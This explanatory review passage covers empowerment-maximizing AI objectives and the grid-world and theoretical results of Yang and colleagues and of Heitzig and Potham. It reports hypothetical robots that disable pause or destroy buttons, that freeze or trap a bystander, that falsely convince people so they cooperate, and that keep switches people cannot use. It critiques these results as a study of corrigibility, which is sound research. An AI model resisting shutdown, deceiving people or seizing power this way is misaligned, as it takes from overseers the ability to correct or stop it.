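Most of these experiments involve one assistant and one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant was not supposed to help. They used four kinds of assistant, each with 100 random five-by-five grids containing walls and boxes. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected the situation three steps later, and compared this with the bystander's influence when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of grids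 in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants had no reason to harm the bystander or to avoid harming it. One stayed on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it didn't help the user. The ability to freeze the bystander mattered most for the goal-inferring assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment assistant's estimates already accounted for a randomly moving bystander.

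These grids don't include an off switch, but an assistant that counts only its user's options would have no reason to let a bystander switch it off, and it could freeze the bystander to prevent that.

Yang and colleagues tried to remedy this by adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective. In 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward as a result.

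It also matters what the assistant counts. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) built an assistant that maximizes the number of choices open to another agent. According to Yang and colleagues, it counts those choices using only the other agent's states, not its actions. Yang and colleagues warn that measures of reachable states can miss a loss of control, because a place can stay reachable when someone else decides whether you get there. For example, a passenger whose driver might go anywhere can end up in many places without choosing any of them. If the driver were switched off, the passenger would lose a great deal by a count of places.

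Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an objective that covers whole populations. For each person, they take every goal g that the person might have and estimate the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if they wanted to. They then compute

X = Σ V(g)²

which works as an effective number of attainable goals. A person who can choose any of k goals with certainty has X = k. Their power in bits is log₂ X.

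The robot essentially tries to keep the sum of 1/X over all people low, both now and later, which protects whoever has the least. Cutting one person from two goals to one adds 1/2 to the sum. If a second person already has two goals, no gain for them can remove more than 1/2. So the robot can't justify taking someone's last real choice by giving another person more.

### Pausing the robot and destroying it

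Heitzig and Potham trained a robot with this objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from the rest of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without estimating where the person wanted to go.

They also gave the clearest analysis of shutdown for this kind of objective. A person can pause and restart the robot with one button and destroy it with another, and the robot can disable either button. Suppose the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, γ is 0.99, and the robot expects the person to use each button 1% of the time. The robot disables both buttons only if the person could reach about one goal without it. Otherwise it disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working. If it expects the person to press the destroy button only 0.1% of the time, it leaves both buttons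 working as long as the person could reach at least 92 goals without it.

A later version of the theory, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), leads to a similar result. In the paper's example, a robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100. If the person is reasonably likely to use the destroy button, the robot disables it. The robot also disables the pause button if it expects the person to use it more than about once in 11 steps.

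The people who most want to stop the robot are therefore the first to lose the means to do so. A more helpful robot also has more reason to resist, because people lose more without it. Heitzig and Potham list corrigibility among the likely benefits of their objective, but a robot that disables its destroy button isn't corrigible as Soares and colleagues defined it. They reply that it is unclear whether the refusal is undesirable, because the robot refuses to be paused or destroyed only when refusing increases people's total power. They are assuming that the robot's estimate of its own usefulness is right, but the risk of a faulty estimate is one of the main reasons for having an off switch.

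Their suggestion to include in the robot's model some chance that the robot will stop working could help with this, because it discourages the robot from making people dependent on it. The model can also include a chance that the robot will become corrupted and start reducing people's power.

The second possibility can reverse the earlier result, in which a far-sighted agent preferred disabling its button, worth 230 nats, to keeping it, worth 222. Suppose that at each step there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that makes the agent leave the person with a single option forever. If the button works, the person notices the fault and switches the agent off at the next step. Disabling the button is now worth 210 nats and keeping it is still worth 222, so the agent keeps it. As in the off-switch game, the agent benefits because the person can notice something it might miss. But once the fault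 occurs, the agent no longer has this reason to leave the button alone, so the button must also be hard to disable.

Counting only people's options doesn't prevent deception either. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or not. If both correctly predict what the other will do, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a 1/3 chance. The objective favors having the robot falsely convince each of them that the other won't cooperate, because then both cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance.

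The robot may also gain more power than the people it serves. In one example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, and fewer than half of the switches have labels that people can read. It hands over the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box.

### Whether unpredictability is freedom

One objection to the fence experiment is that a person's life can be unpredictable without being free. Path entropy counts chance as well as choice, so it is the same for a person who can choose among nine trains to known destinations as for a person whose only train goes to one of the nine at random. An agent that maximized people's path entropy might even disrupt a reliable railway to increase that entropy.

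Heitzig and Potham's measure answers this objection well. The person who chooses among nine trains has log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of power. For the person on the random train, each goal has a probability of 1/9, so X is 9 × (1/9)² = 1/9 and the power is about −3.2 bits. Heitzig and Potham chose to square the probabilities partly because this gives pure chance and full control equal and opposite scores.

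In *Lunar Lander*, Du and colleagues used the spread of final positions, which doesn't have this protection. They acknowledge that this measure assumes noise is about equally strong everywhere. Where noise varies, the assistant might steer a person toward noisier situations.

Even when people have full control, more options can leave them worse off if they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. When there are many options, the small chances of error add up. Their robot would offer this person about 19 options, whereas a robot that maximized ordinary empowerment would offer as many as possible.

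### People who want fewer options

People often want to close options, as when they sign contracts, sell houses or delete accounts. An agent that values keeping people's options open may get in the way, as the hovering copilot did when the pilot wanted to land.

Heitzig and Potham's most extreme example is a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases a person's power because it gives them one more attainable goal, but taking it would end nearly all their other possibilities. If the person can otherwise reach 100 goals and γ is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person will take it is below about one in a million. Many people would approve of this for the pill, but the robot would reason the same way about a destroy button.

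One reply is that the ability to close an option is also valuable under this objective. If a robot never carried out irreversible commands, people couldn't reach any goal that required one. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect their robot to obey such commands eventually, after checking that they aren't mistakes. In their example, the robot asks for confirmation once if the person makes an error 10% of the time. The reply works for a choice between two tasks, where obeying ends the interaction either way. It is less convincing for permanent shutdown, where the robot weighs one goal against all the later goals it expects to help with.

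Designers could also use people's power as a limit rather than a target. The robot would do what its user asks unless it expected this to reduce people's power in the long run. It would have no reason to keep adding options that nobody wants. But it could still refuse to shut down if it believed people would be less powerful without it, so designers would have to exempt shutdown from the limit.

The robot could also learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight than goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between an agent that only empowers people and one that only assists them. Such a robot could learn that a pilot wants to land, or that its owner wants it off. But it could also be wrong about what people want, which is the problem that made Du and colleagues' goal-inferring assistants fail. If it wrongly concluded that its owner wanted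 it on, it would again have a reason to block the button.
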